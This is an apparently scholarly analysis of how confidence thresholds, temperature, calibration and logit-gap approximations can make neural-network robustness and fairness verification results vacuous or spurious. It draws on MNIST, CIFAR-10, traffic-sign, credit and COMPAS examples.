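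The detailed charts for strong robustness cover 440 queries across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The 90 trivial cases make up 20.5% of these, or 19.7% if the pooled chart also includes the 18 ImageNet queries. Either way, about 20 percentage points of the reported safe share would come from queries that place no requirement on the network's behaviour near the seed.

How much this inflates the result depends on what one would do with the 90 cases instead.

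| Alternative to counting the 90 cases as safe | Reduction in the pooled safe share |
|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as safe | 20.5 percentage points |
| Remove them from the total | 10.2 points, if half of the other 350 queries are safe |
| Use their verdicts under standard robustness | 6.1 points |

The middle row depends on the other collections. If 175 of the remaining 350 queries are safe, the true share is 50%, and adding 90 trivial cases raises it to 265 of 440, or 60.2%. The effect shrinks as the other networks do better.

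The last row is smaller because 63 of the 90 queries have a proof of standard robustness, leaving only 27 extra passes. But the chart is about strong robustness, a stronger property that also limits how far confidence may fall. The rerun found no substantive pass for strong robustness above a τ2 of 15%, so 20.5 points is the more appropriate figure for the chart.

Trivial cases do not depend on τ2, so including them would add the same 90 passes to the chart at 30%, 35% and 40%. The safe share would then seem to fall more slowly than it does among the queries that the property tests. Trivial cases also never need a verifier, so including them lowers the percentage of timeouts and makes the method look faster.

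The true number of trivial cases is probably higher than 90. The first version of the paper shows a CIFAR-10 photograph of an airplane with 51.18% confidence and one of a truck with 51.04%. Both would be trivially safe with τ1 at 57.5%.

The average is further evidence of this. The traffic sign seeds are all at 100%. If the MNIST seeds average about 23%, as the two example digits suggest, the CIFAR-10 seeds must average roughly 60% to bring the overall figure to 57.5%. Several of the CIFAR-10 seeds in the paper have a confidence above 85%, so a good number of the others are probably below the threshold. The paper gives no count of trivial cases for CIFAR-10.

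### Relaxed robustness has no trivial category

Afzal and colleagues report trivial cases only for strong robustness. They also tested relaxed robustness, at thresholds of 0%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%.

No MNIST seed reaches 60% confidence, so at the four higher thresholds a relaxed pass on MNIST is vacuous unless the confidence rises to τ somewhere else in the neighbourhood.

Such rises do occur on other images. In the first version of the paper, the airplane image with 51.18% confidence reaches 95.39% after a perturbation of up to 16/255, so relaxed robustness is not vacuous for that query even at a 95% threshold.

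On MNIST, safe verdicts became more common as the threshold rose, and above 80% the timeouts disappeared. Afzal and colleagues attribute this to a smaller search space, which lets the verifier finish with its quicker methods. Vacuous queries would produce the same pattern. If rough bounds on the outputs already show that no class can reach 90% near the seed, the verifier can prove the query safe without establishing which class comes first. But a substantive pass can be just as quick, so neither the verdicts nor the running times show which passes are vacuous.

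Any of the 90 MNIST queries could therefore pass vacuously at each of the four higher thresholds, but the number that do may range from zero to the full number of safe verdicts. The inflation for relaxed robustness is unknown.

### Traffic signs with 100% confidence

By contrast, the traffic sign networks had 100% confidence on every seed, so a τ1 of 57.5% exempted no seeds and strong robustness had no trivial cases.

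Relaxed robustness did not help these networks either. At every threshold, 42 of the 45 queries were unsafe, three timed out and none were safe. The paper describes this as surprising and reports the same result at an additional threshold of 98%.

The counterexamples explain why. One network classifies an 80 km/h speed limit sign with 100% confidence, but after a perturbation of up to 5/255, it classifies the sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. In another counterexample, a right-of-way sign is misclassified as a warning of ice or snow with 98.19% confidence. The confidence in these misclassifications is high enough to violate the relaxed property at all the thresholds tested. Afzal and colleagues call this a red flag because a person would have little reason to check such confident answers.

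Strong robustness gave almost the same verdicts. The only difference they report is one timeout that became unsafe when τ2 reached 40%.

With τ1 at 57.5%, strong robustness gives the MNIST networks a safe share of 100% and the traffic sign networks 0%. The traffic sign networks are less robust, but strong robustness exaggerates the difference, since the MNIST safe share was 70% under standard robustness.

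Switching from standard to strong robustness also reverses the order of the other two collections. Under standard robustness, the CIFAR-10 networks had a slightly higher safe share than the MNIST networks, at 72%. Under strong robustness, the MNIST networks moved ahead because they had no unsafe verdicts, while the CIFAR-10 networks had some. The collections aren't directly comparable because their images and tolerances differ. But the same reversal could happen with two networks for the same task, and a buyer who compared standard safe shares would then prefer the network with the lower confidence.

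### Which other counts are affected?

These experiments show that a single threshold can make every query in a collection vacuous. They come from one group and mostly use one choice of τ1, so we can't tell from them how common vacuous passes are in other publications.

Counts for standard robustness do not have this problem, because the seed always meets the condition. The benchmarks that Afzal and colleagues used all test standard robustness, so the competition's own safe counts on them contain no vacuous passes of this kind. The 90 MNIST queries became vacuous only when Afzal and colleagues added a confidence condition.

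A vacuous pass matters more for the global properties that Athavale and colleagues verified in 2024 than for local ones. A global property gives one verdict for a network's whole input domain, so if that verdict is vacuous, there are no others to rely on. A local experiment produces many verdicts, and if a fifth of them are vacuous, the rest are still informative.

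## Why can an accurate network have confidence below the threshold?

A classifier's answer depends only on which logit is largest, but its confidence also depends on how far apart the logits are. Dividing every logit by the same number greater than 1 leaves every answer unchanged but moves the logits closer together, which lowers the confidence. A network can therefore be right on almost every input and never reach a threshold of 90%, or even 25%.

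### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The number that divides the logits is known as the temperature, T:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(y/T) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{e^{y_1/T} + e^{y_2/T} + \dots + e^{y_m/T}}$$

With two classes and a logit gap of 4, the confidence changes as follows:

| Temperature | Gap after division | Confidence | Above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 99.97% | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | Yes |
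| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | No |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | No |

Suppose that 4 is the largest gap this network produces anywhere in its domain. A global robustness property with a threshold of 90% constrains the network at a temperature of 1 but is vacuous at any temperature above about 1.82, even though the network's answer to each input stays the same. Dividing the weights and biases of the last layer by 4 also makes the property vacuous, so this can happen without an explicit temperature setting.

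A higher temperature also makes a property easier to satisfy even before the property becomes vacuous. The one-dimensional network with logits x and 0 shows this on the domain from −2 to 2. We calculated the figures below for the asymmetric global property at a threshold of 75%.

| Temperature | Share of the domain above 75% confidence | Largest tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.549 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.099 |
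| 1.5 | 18% | 1.648 |
| 2 | 0% | Any (vacuous) |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes the network look 50% more robust because the guarantee covers fewer inputs, even though the decision boundary hasn't moved.

Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. As T approaches zero, the confidence approaches 100% on every input except those where the top classes are exactly tied, and the property approaches unconditional global robustness, which no useful classifier has. So the same classifier can pass or fail at a threshold of 75% depending on the temperature, which doesn't affect the classes it predicts.

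### How large a gap does a threshold need?

With more than two classes, the gap alone doesn't determine the confidence, but it does limit it to a range. Call the largest logit $y_1$ and divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{y_1}$:

$$\mathrm{conf} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_1-y_2)} + \dots + e^{-(y_1-y_m)}}$$

The denominator contains one exponential for each of the m − 1 losing classes. The runner-up contributes $e^{-g}$, where g is the logit gap, and no other class can contribute more. Together they contribute at least $e^{-g}$ and at most (m − 1) times that, so

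$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-g}} \ \le\ \mathrm{conf} \ \le\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Verifiers handle gaps more easily than exponentials, so Athavale and colleagues (2024) use these bounds, and Afzal and colleagues use a version of them. The confidence equals the lower bound when all the losing classes tie, and it comes close to the upper bound when one losing class scores far above the others. The clean stop sign has a gap of 2 and three classes, so its confidence must lie between 78.7% and 88.1%, and it is in fact 84.4%.

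Solving the lower bound for g gives the gap that guarantees a confidence of τ, which is ln((m − 1)τ/(1 − τ)):

| Confidence | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.60 | 7.31 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 9.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.79 | 11.50 |

The column for two classes also gives the smallest gap that can reach a given confidence with any number of classes. For example, a network with 1,000 classes needs a gap of at least 2.20 to reach 90%, and may need up to 9.10.

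A network that distinguishes more classes therefore needs a larger gap to be sure of reaching the same threshold. A gap of 4 gives 98.2% confidence with two classes, but it guarantees only 85.8% with ten and 5.2% with 1,000.

With two classes, we can correct for temperature by adjusting the threshold. A threshold of 90% at a temperature of 1 covers the same inputs as a threshold of 63.4% at a temperature of 4. With more classes, this conversion is not generally possible, because temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

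Suppose a ten-class network classifies two inputs correctly. Input A has a gap of 2 between its top two logits, and only one other class has a logit high enough to matter. Input B has a gap of 3, but the other nine classes tie for second. At a temperature of 1, the network's confidence is about 88% on A and 69% on B. At a temperature of 0.25, it is 99.97% on A and 99.99% on B. A threshold set between the two confidences would therefore exempt only B at the first temperature and only A at the second.

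### The 23% ceiling on handwritten digits

The MNIST networks that passed strong robustness vacuously seem to be an extreme case of small logits. Afzal and colleagues publish two seed confidences for these networks, 23.56% and 23.18%, both from the largest of the three.

Suppose a network gives the correct digit a score of 1 and the other nine a score of 0. This pattern is called one-hot, and it's as clear an answer as one could want. Softmax turns it into

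$$\frac{e}{e+9} \approx 23.2\%$$

If the nine losing classes tie, the two published confidences correspond to leads of 1.02 and 1.00 over those classes. Both leads are unlikely to be so close to 1 unless the network had learned to produce one-hot scores.

Networks learn such scores when trained with squared error. This loss function adds up the squared differences between the ten scores and the one-hot target, so it penalizes a score of 5 for the correct digit as much as a score of −3. Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. It is still 1.46 for one-hot scores and falls as the gap between the correct digit's score and the others grows, so training continues to widen that gap.

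We infer from the confidence values that the three networks were trained with squared error, but we couldn't confirm which loss the designers used. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes three fully connected networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers of 256 neurons each, proposed by the team behind the verifier VeriNet, and traces them to the 2020 competition. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group that entered VeriNet in that competition, reports that it also provided three fully connected MNIST networks. Neither description mentions the loss. Researchers do train such networks with squared error, as in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), but that doesn't show that these three were.

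Another possible explanation is that the networks already end in a softmax layer and the experiment applied softmax a second time. The first softmax would limit every score to between 0 and 1, so the second could give a confidence of at most 23.2%. The largest network has a confidence of 23.56% on the handwritten 4, which rules out this explanation for that network.

If the inference is right, the thresholds in the experiments mean something quite different on the network's own scale. The table shows how far the top score has to be above the other nine to meet each threshold, assuming those nine are tied.

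| Softmax confidence | Lead over the other classes | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.46 | τ2 in the rerun |
| 17% | 0.61 | τ2 in the rerun |
| 20% | 0.81 | τ2 in the rerun |
| 22% | 0.93 | τ1 in the rerun |
| 23.2% | 1.00 | None (one-hot scores) |
| 25% | 1.10 | None |
| 57.5% | 2.50 | τ1 in the main experiment |

A seed could reach the original τ1 of 57.5% only if its top score were about two and a half times its training target. Even a threshold of 25% would apply only to seeds whose top score exceeds that target by at least 10%.

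The rerun also looks stricter on this scale. With τ1 at 22% and τ2 at 20%, the seed's lead must be at least 0.93 and every neighbour's lead must stay above 0.81, even though the thresholds are only two percentage points apart. With τ2 at 15%, the lead can fall by half. This may be why substantive passes disappeared once τ2 rose above 15%.

The low softmax values may also make it hard to see how confident the network is when it is wrong. A network that minimises squared error on one-hot targets ideally learns to output the probability of each class, so a score of 0.9 already means 90%. If the runner-up has the remaining 0.1, softmax turns the 90% into about 21%.

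The network classifies the altered 4 as a 9 with a softmax confidence of 21.18%. If its scores before softmax add up to one and are zero for all digits except 4 and 9, the 9 scores about 0.9 and the 4 about 0.1. Relaxed robustness with a 60% threshold would exempt this as a low-confidence mistake, even though the network scores the wrong digit far higher than the right one.

### Traffic signs at the other extreme

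The traffic sign networks have 100% confidence on every seed, and this may also be largely due to the scale of their logits. Afzal and colleagues explain that these networks use a sign operator, which turns each value into 1, −1 or 0. If the last layer adds up hundreds of these values with weights of a similar size, gaps of 10 or more between the two largest logits would be common. With the 43 classes in this collection, a gap of 10 guarantees a confidence of at least 99.8%. The paper doesn't report the logits, so this explanation is a guess.

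No traffic sign query passed relaxed robustness at any threshold tested. A high enough temperature would push the confidence on every input below 60%, and the property would then hold for all 45 queries, even though the network would still mistake the 80 km/h sign for 120 km/h.

The original counterexamples still matter, because operators see the softmax values that the network actually produces.

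### What calibration measures

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the inputs to which it assigns 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort test inputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. An invented example with 1,000 images:

| Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
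|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 300 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 100 | 55% | 30% | 25 points |

The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of images in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in group k and n is the total. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 25, or 10 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference in any group, which is 25 points in the example. Athavale and colleagues mention both measures and say to reduce the maximum where accurate confidence is crucial.

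Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The method chooses the temperature that best fits the network's confidence to the correct answers on a separate set of labelled examples. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were often overconfident, and correcting this takes a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence. Calibrating a network can therefore bring its confidence below the threshold and make a robustness property vacuous.

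Temperature scaling can also correct an underconfident network, by raising its confidence. Suppose a digit classifier is right 97% of the time but always produces one-hot scores, so its confidence is always 23.2%. Its expected calibration error is about 74 percentage points. A temperature of 0.18 raises the confidence to about 97% without changing any answer.

If the MNIST networks behave like this, a similar correction would raise the confidence on most of their seeds above the τ1 of 57.5%. Strong robustness would then apply to these seeds, and any of them with a known misclassification nearby would fail it.

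Adversarial training may also lower confidence because the network learns from images that an attack has altered to make them as hard as possible to classify. If the network still gets 30% of these images wrong and can't distinguish them from the ones it gets right, its cross-entropy loss is lowest when its confidence is about 70%. Clean images look much like the altered ones, so the network may have low confidence on them too, even though it classifies more of them correctly.

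The CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 competition report gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Its accuracy is 83.54% on clean images and between 66.04% and 72.62% under attack, depending on how the timeouts would have turned out. If its confidence matched its accuracy under attack, it would be underconfident on clean images by 11 to 17.5 points. The report doesn't give the network's confidence, so this is only an illustration.

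All eight CIFAR-10 networks in Afzal and colleagues' experiments were adversarially trained. Their average confidence on the seeds is probably only about 60%, judging by the average of 57.5% over all four collections. This fits the explanation, but the experiments include no ordinarily trained network on the same images for comparison.

### Does miscalibration excuse a vacuous pass?

Athavale and colleagues responded to the risk of vacuous passes in 2024 by saying that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. They describe this as miscalibration and call it orthogonal to their work, since other researchers are already trying to reduce calibration errors.

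Good accuracy and good calibration together rule out vacuous passes at thresholds below the accuracy minus the calibration error, as long as the test inputs lie in the verified domain. A network's average confidence on a test set can differ from its accuracy by at most the expected calibration error. If the accuracy is 94% and the calibration error is 5 points, the average confidence is at least 89%, so at least one test input has a confidence of 89% or more. A global property at a threshold of 85% therefore can't be vacuous.

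But this works only if someone measures the calibration error. Athavale and colleagues report the accuracy of their four networks, which ranges from 71% to 94%, but not their calibration. Low confidence is undesirable in a network, but that doesn't make a vacuous proof any more informative.

Low confidence can be correct on a hard task, although the reply assumes it must be a defect in a good network. Suppose 70% is the highest accuracy anyone can reach when predicting loan defaults from the available data, and a network reaches it with 70% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but every confidence-based global property with a threshold of 70% or more is still vacuous for it.

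This could matter for the credit risk network from the 2024 paper, which is 71% accurate and globally robust at a threshold of 75%. If the network is well calibrated, its average confidence is also about 71%, which is below the threshold. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 50%, so the network's confidence could then be above 75% for at most 84% of applicants, and above 90% for at most about 53%. We calculated these limits ourselves, and the true shares may be much lower.

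Calibration also affects verification, because temperature scaling changes which inputs a property covers. Raising the temperature never increases the confidence on any input, so if relaxed robustness or either global property holds at one temperature, it also holds at every higher temperature with the same threshold, although it may become vacuous. Lowering the temperature can bring new inputs above the threshold, and the property may fail on them.

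A higher temperature can change strong robustness in either direction. It may lower the seed's confidence below τ1, which exempts the seed, or it may cause a failure by lowering a neighbour's confidence to τ2 or below while the seed's stays above τ1. A developer who calibrates a network after verifying it may therefore have to verify it again.

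## Which threshold does the verifier actually check?

Most verifiers can't directly check whether a network's confidence reaches a threshold such as 80%, because they handle only piecewise-linear functions and softmax contains exponentials. Researchers therefore replace the confidence condition with a linear approximation, which shifts the threshold. With ten classes, a counterexample to relaxed robustness at 80% may have a confidence of only 31%.

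### Why a safe verdict stays sound

In relaxed robustness and both global properties, the confidence condition determines which inputs the property covers. If an approximation of that condition left out some of these inputs, the verifier could miss a confident mistake and wrongly return "safe". The published methods therefore use approximations that cover every input that reaches τ and some that don't. A proof for this larger set also holds for the inputs that reach τ, so a "safe" verdict is sound. But a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it is one of the extra inputs and doesn't violate the stated property.

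Strong robustness requires every neighbour's confidence to exceed τ2, so the approximation has to require a confidence higher than τ2. Every neighbour that passes this stricter test has a confidence above τ2, but some that fail it may too. The other threshold, τ1, needs no approximation because it applies only to the seed.

### A sigmoid made of straight segments

A given logit gap produces the lowest confidence when all the losing classes tie. In their 2024 method, Athavale and colleagues always assume this worst case. They also replace the sigmoid curve, which converts the gap into a confidence, with 35 straight segments that the verifier Marabou can handle. The resulting estimate never exceeds the true confidence, and it falls short by at most

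$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2} + 2\delta$$

Here n is the number of classes and δ is the largest error of the straight segments, which the implementation limits to 0.005. Without the sigmoid term, the bound is zero for two classes, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten.

To compensate for the underestimate, the method subtracts the bound from the threshold. To certify a three-class network at 90%, it therefore searches for counterexamples with an estimated confidence above about 73%. With ten classes, it would have to search above 40%. The soundness theorem also assumes that the estimate is above 50%, so by our calculation the method could not certify a ten-class network at any threshold below 100%. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five classes.

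### Testing the logit gap instead

Teuber, Kern and colleagues introduced a simpler approximation in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). They wanted to prove that a compressed copy of a network gives the same answer as the original wherever the original is confident. Their condition requires the largest logit to exceed every other logit by at least

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Afzal and colleagues use the same gap for relaxed robustness. Athavale and colleagues adopted it in 2026 for their tool TwoSafe, which puts it into a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints. For each pair of classes, a solution consists of two nearby inputs, one where the first class leads by the required gap and one where the second class does. If no pair of classes has a solution, the symmetric property holds. For the asymmetric property, the second input needs no particular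 confidence, so its required gap is zero.

The logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest softmax values. A threshold of 80% gives a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, so the test checks whether the top class is at least four times as likely as the runner-up. A ratio of four to one means 80% and 20% when there are two classes, but with ten classes it could mean 30.8% for the top class and 7.7% for each of the other nine. A misclassification with 30.8% confidence can therefore pass the test for 80% confidence, and the verifier reports it as a counterexample.

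With m classes, the lowest confidence that can pass the test is

$$\frac{\tau}{\tau+(m-1)(1-\tau)}$$

The next table shows the lowest confidence that a reported counterexample could have. The values come from the formula above and, for the 2024 method, the error bound without its small sigmoid term.

| Stated threshold | Gap tested | 5 classes, 2024 method | 5 classes, gap test | 10 classes, gap test |
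|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 26.7% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 30.8% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 56.7% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 61.7% | 82.6% | 67.9% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 65.7% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

The two methods are almost equally imprecise at 60%, but the gap test is far more precise at 99%. *Revisiting Differential Verification* attributes this difference to the gap test's error, which shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches 100%. At its largest, that error equals the main term of the 2024 bound, which the older method subtracts at every threshold.

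The gap test becomes less precise as the number of classes grows. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a counterexample at a 90% threshold could have a confidence of 0.9%.

Afzal and colleagues derive the lower limit, but in describing their experiments they write that an unsafe result indicates a counterexample with confidence above τ. With more than two classes, the approximation doesn't guarantee confidence that high.

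### Strong robustness can fail at the seed

For strong robustness, Afzal and colleagues require the seed's class to lead the runner-up by at least ln((m − 1)τ2/(1 − τ2)), which guarantees a confidence of τ2 no matter how many other classes are strong rivals. With ten classes and a τ2 of 30%, this gap is 1.35, so the seed's class must be about 3.86 times as likely as the runner-up. A neighbour with 79% for the seed's class and 21% for one other class just misses this ratio, so the verifier reports a violation even though the confidence is far above 30%.

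The seed itself can fail in the same way. Suppose a network classifies a clean photograph as a ship with 60% confidence and gives "truck" 35%. The 60% exceeds the main experiment's τ1 of 57.5%, so the property applies, and it is twice τ2. But it is only 1.7 times the confidence for "truck", so the verifier can return "unsafe" with the unaltered photograph as the counterexample. That result would not be evidence of how the network responds to noise.

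This also affects the MNIST rerun with lower thresholds. At a τ2 of 20%, the top digit must be 2.25 times as likely as the runner-up. Suppose the network scores the correct digit at 1, one other digit at 0.3 and the rest at 0. Its confidence is then 22.5%, which is above both τ2 and the τ1 of 22%, but the ratio is only 2.01, so the seed would fail even without any perturbation.

We don't know whether any of the MNIST seeds have scores like these, and the paper doesn't report how many of the counterexamples really have a confidence of 20% or less.

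### Another look at MNIST under relaxed robustness

It was unclear how many of the 90 MNIST queries pass relaxed robustness vacuously. The gap test gives some indication, although the interpretation that follows is ours.

The two published seed confidences limit the logit gaps of those seeds to about 1. Suppose that the gap stays near 1 and the confidence near 23% throughout the neighbourhood of every seed. Relaxed robustness as stated is then vacuous at 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. But the verifier tests the gap:

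| Stated threshold | Gap tested | Does a gap of 1 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 80% | 1.39 | No |
| 90% | 2.20 | No |
| 95% | 2.94 | No |

At the 60% threshold, the verifier still has to search for misclassified inputs with a gap of at least 0.41, and it may find some. A likely example is the altered 4 that the largest network classifies as a 9. If its top two scores are about 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8, and the verifier would report a violation. At 80%, this input no longer counts as a violation, because its confidence of 21.18% limits the gap to 0.88.

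A gap of exactly 1 corresponds to a threshold of 73.1%. If no gap exceeds 1, no input meets the verifier's condition above that threshold, which would explain why the MNIST timeouts disappear beyond 80%. Afzal and colleagues attribute this to a smaller search space, but on our reading the search space is empty.

Their chart of the MNIST results offers a partial check, because if the reading is right, the unsafe verdicts should disappear along with the timeouts. The accompanying discussion reports that unsafe cases decrease as the threshold rises, but not whether they reach zero. Any unsafe verdict at 90% would mean that a misclassified neighbour has a gap of at least about 2.20, which would refute the reading for that query. Finding none would not confirm the reading, because misclassified neighbours could have small gaps while correctly classified ones have large gaps.

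Two seed confidences from a single network are weak evidence about all 90 queries. A perturbation can also widen the gap, as it probably did for the CIFAR-10 airplane. The verdict can change only for the 27 queries without a proof of standard robustness.

### How spurious counterexamples hide vacuity

When the verifier checks an approximate condition, an unsafe verdict doesn't prove that the stated property has counterexamples, so the property may still be vacuous. If our reading of MNIST is right, no input reaches 60% confidence, and the stated property is already vacuous at that threshold. The verifier can still return "unsafe" because some misclassified inputs have a gap above 0.41. Someone who compares the results at 60% and 80% would then wrongly conclude that the network's mistakes have confidences between those two values.

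The approximation can also make a safe verdict more informative than the stated property. Suppose a ten-class network never exceeds 50% confidence, but its top class is often more than four times as likely as the runner-up. Relaxed robustness at 80% is vacuous for this network, but a proof from the gap test would still show that no input near the seed gets a different class that is at least four times as likely as the runner-up. Readers would know about this substantive guarantee only if the paper reported the gap tested.

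### Running the counterexample through the network

A counterexample is a concrete input, so anyone can run it through the original network and calculate the exact softmax values. This takes one forward pass per input.

If a counterexample to relaxed robustness really has a confidence of at least τ, it violates the stated property and shows that the property isn't vacuous. If its confidence is only 31% and τ is 80%, it disproves the property for thresholds up to 31%, but the result at 80% is undecided because the verifier may have missed a genuine counterexample elsewhere. For strong robustness, replaying the counterexample shows whether the class has changed or the confidence has really fallen to τ2 or below.

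Athavale and colleagues did this in 2024 for a three-class network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They tested global fairness, which requires the class to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes, in this case ethnicity. As in the asymmetric property, at least one of the two inputs must have a confidence above the threshold. The verifier reported a counterexample at a threshold of 99% and a proof at 99.9%. When they ran the reported counterexample through the network, the network's confidence was 96.9%.

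The network is therefore unfair at every threshold below 96.9% and fair at 99.9% and above. Its fairness between those values is unresolved, including at 99%, although the paper's results table lists a counterexample for that threshold.

In their 2026 comparison, Athavale and colleagues mark as spurious all ten counterexamples that the older method reported across a five-class particle physics network and a five-class aircraft network. TwoSafe proved that the property holds in five of these cases, so no genuine counterexample can exist there. It timed out in the other five, so the property remains undecided. Athavale and colleagues attribute the spurious counterexamples to the coarse softmax approximation. They give its error as up to 0.40 for five classes, although the 2024 formula gives about 0.34 even with the sigmoid term.

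TwoSafe replays every candidate automatically. It returns "unsafe" only if the network itself violates the property. Otherwise, it divides the search region and continues. An imprecise approximation can therefore cause a timeout but not a false "unsafe".

Afzal and colleagues write that they saw no counterexamples with errors, but they are referring to the layers they add to the network, not the softmax approximation. With their settings, those layers can shift a comparison between logits by at most 0.0002.

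The paper doesn't report how many counterexamples to relaxed robustness reach the stated threshold. For the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, a counterexample at the 95% threshold could have a confidence of just 31%. Both published examples exceed 98%, so they are genuine counterexamples. Checking the confidence of the MNIST counterexamples at the 60% threshold would show whether any of them reach 60%.

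## When robustness is proved for all confident inputs, do any exist?

A single input above the threshold keeps a global robustness proof from being vacuous. Athavale and colleagues published proofs for four networks in 2024 but reported a confident input for only one. In 2026, they looked for confident inputs for another set of four networks and found them for three.

### Two copies of the same network

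A verifier such as Marabou normally handles one input to one network, but global robustness compares two inputs. In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues solve this with self-composition, which treats two identical copies of the network as one larger network. One copy receives x, the other receives y, and constraints keep the two inputs within ε of each other. Marabou then searches for a pair where the first copy is confident and the second gives a different class. Marabou cannot directly express "a different class", so the method runs a separate query for each class the first copy might output.

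The four networks have at most 50 neurons each, because doubling a network makes it much harder to verify. They all make predictions about people from public tables of records.

| Network | Prediction | Classes | Accuracy | Reported as globally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 2 | 71% | Above 75% confidence |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 2 | 77% | Above 50% |
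| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 2 | 94% | Above 50% |
| COMPAS | Risk of reoffending | 3 | 74% | Above 50% |

For German Credit, Athavale and colleagues varied the threshold from 50% to 90% and the tolerance from 0.001 to 1.0. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%, even for the larger tolerances. For the other three networks, each proof took 50 seconds or less.

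In the fairness tests, German Credit passed at a threshold of 50% for both gender and age. COMPAS failed for gender at every threshold tried. For ethnicity, the counterexample at 99% took 26 seconds to find, and the proof at 99.9% took almost three hours.

That counterexample's true confidence of 96.9% is the only one the paper gives for an individual COMPAS input. It shows that the network's robustness proof above 50% isn't vacuous, but it is below the 99.9% threshold of the fairness proof. With three classes, 96.9% confidence corresponds to a logit gap between 3.4 and 4.1, whereas 99.9% needs a gap of at least 6.9. The network may produce gaps that large for some defendants. If it doesn't, the fairness proof is vacuous because no input reaches 99.9% confidence.

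For German Credit, the reported results allow a partial check of whether the robustness proof is vacuous, because the tolerances go up to 1.0.

### When every pair counts as close

Suppose ε is so large that any two inputs in the domain are within ε of each other. If one input has a confidence above τ, asymmetric robustness requires every other input to have the same class. A network can therefore pass only if its confidence never exceeds τ or if it assigns the whole domain a single class. Under symmetric robustness, the network may also assign several classes, but all the confident inputs must still share one.

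A smaller tolerance can have the same effect. For example, we calculated the lowest threshold at which the one-dimensional network with logits x and 0 is asymmetrically robust on the domain from −2 to 2.

| Tolerance ε | Lowest threshold with a proof | Share of the domain above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0% |
| 4 (whole domain) | 88.1% | 0% |

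The lowest safe threshold rises with the tolerance until ε reaches 2, half the width of the domain. It then stays at 88.1%, the network's highest confidence anywhere, so searching for it only measures how confident the network can get.

This may be what happened with German Credit. The counterexamples below 70% show that the network predicts both classes, which rules out the single-class explanation. If a tolerance of 1.0 covers the whole domain, no possible applicant receives a confidence above 75%, and the proof is vacuous. The 75% threshold that the binary search returned would then be the network's maximum confidence, to the nearest five percentage points.

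Whether 1.0 covers the whole domain depends on how Athavale and colleagues scaled the inputs, which the paper doesn't state. The following table shows what we would infer in each case.

| Input scaling | Pairs within a tolerance of 1.0 | What the proof at 75% would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, categories can change | All pairs | No input exceeds 75% |
| 0 to 1, categories fixed | All pairs with the same categories | Numbers alone never change a confident answer |
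| −1 to 1, categories fixed | Pairs up to half of each numerical range apart | Confident inputs are far from any numerical boundary |
| Raw units, such as the loan amount | Only very similar applicants | Little about whether confident inputs exist |

The paper counts any change of category as a distance of 1, so a tolerance of 1.0 should let every category change. However, the COMPAS robustness queries probably held categories fixed or used tolerances below 1. The paper reports COMPAS as robust above 50% confidence, but its fairness counterexample is a pair of defendants with different ethnicities and different predictions, one of them made with 96.9% confidence. If the robustness queries had allowed ethnicity to change, this pair should have violated robustness at every threshold below 96.9%.

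If the German Credit queries also held categories fixed, the whole-domain argument applies separately to each combination of categories. With numbers scaled from 0 to 1, either no applicant with a given job, housing and loan purpose exceeds 75% confidence, or all such applicants get the same answer, whatever the size and length of the loan. It would be odd if a credit model's confident answers never depended on the size of the loan, so this case also suggests that few inputs, if any, exceed 75%.

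The network's accuracy supports the same conclusion. The public German Credit dataset contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, so always answering "good" would be right 70% of the time, only one percentage point below the network's accuracy. A network that had learned little more than this base rate would give most applicants a confidence of about 70%, just below the lowest confidence the proofs cover.

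We therefore think the proof is probably vacuous or close to it. We infer this from the reported thresholds and the base rate, and a different input scaling could change the conclusion. Running the 1,000 applicants through the network would show how many it classifies with more than 75% confidence.

### Proofs at the lowest possible threshold

The Adult and Law School networks have only two classes, so a confidence threshold of 50% exempts only exact ties, and a proof at that threshold can hardly be vacuous.

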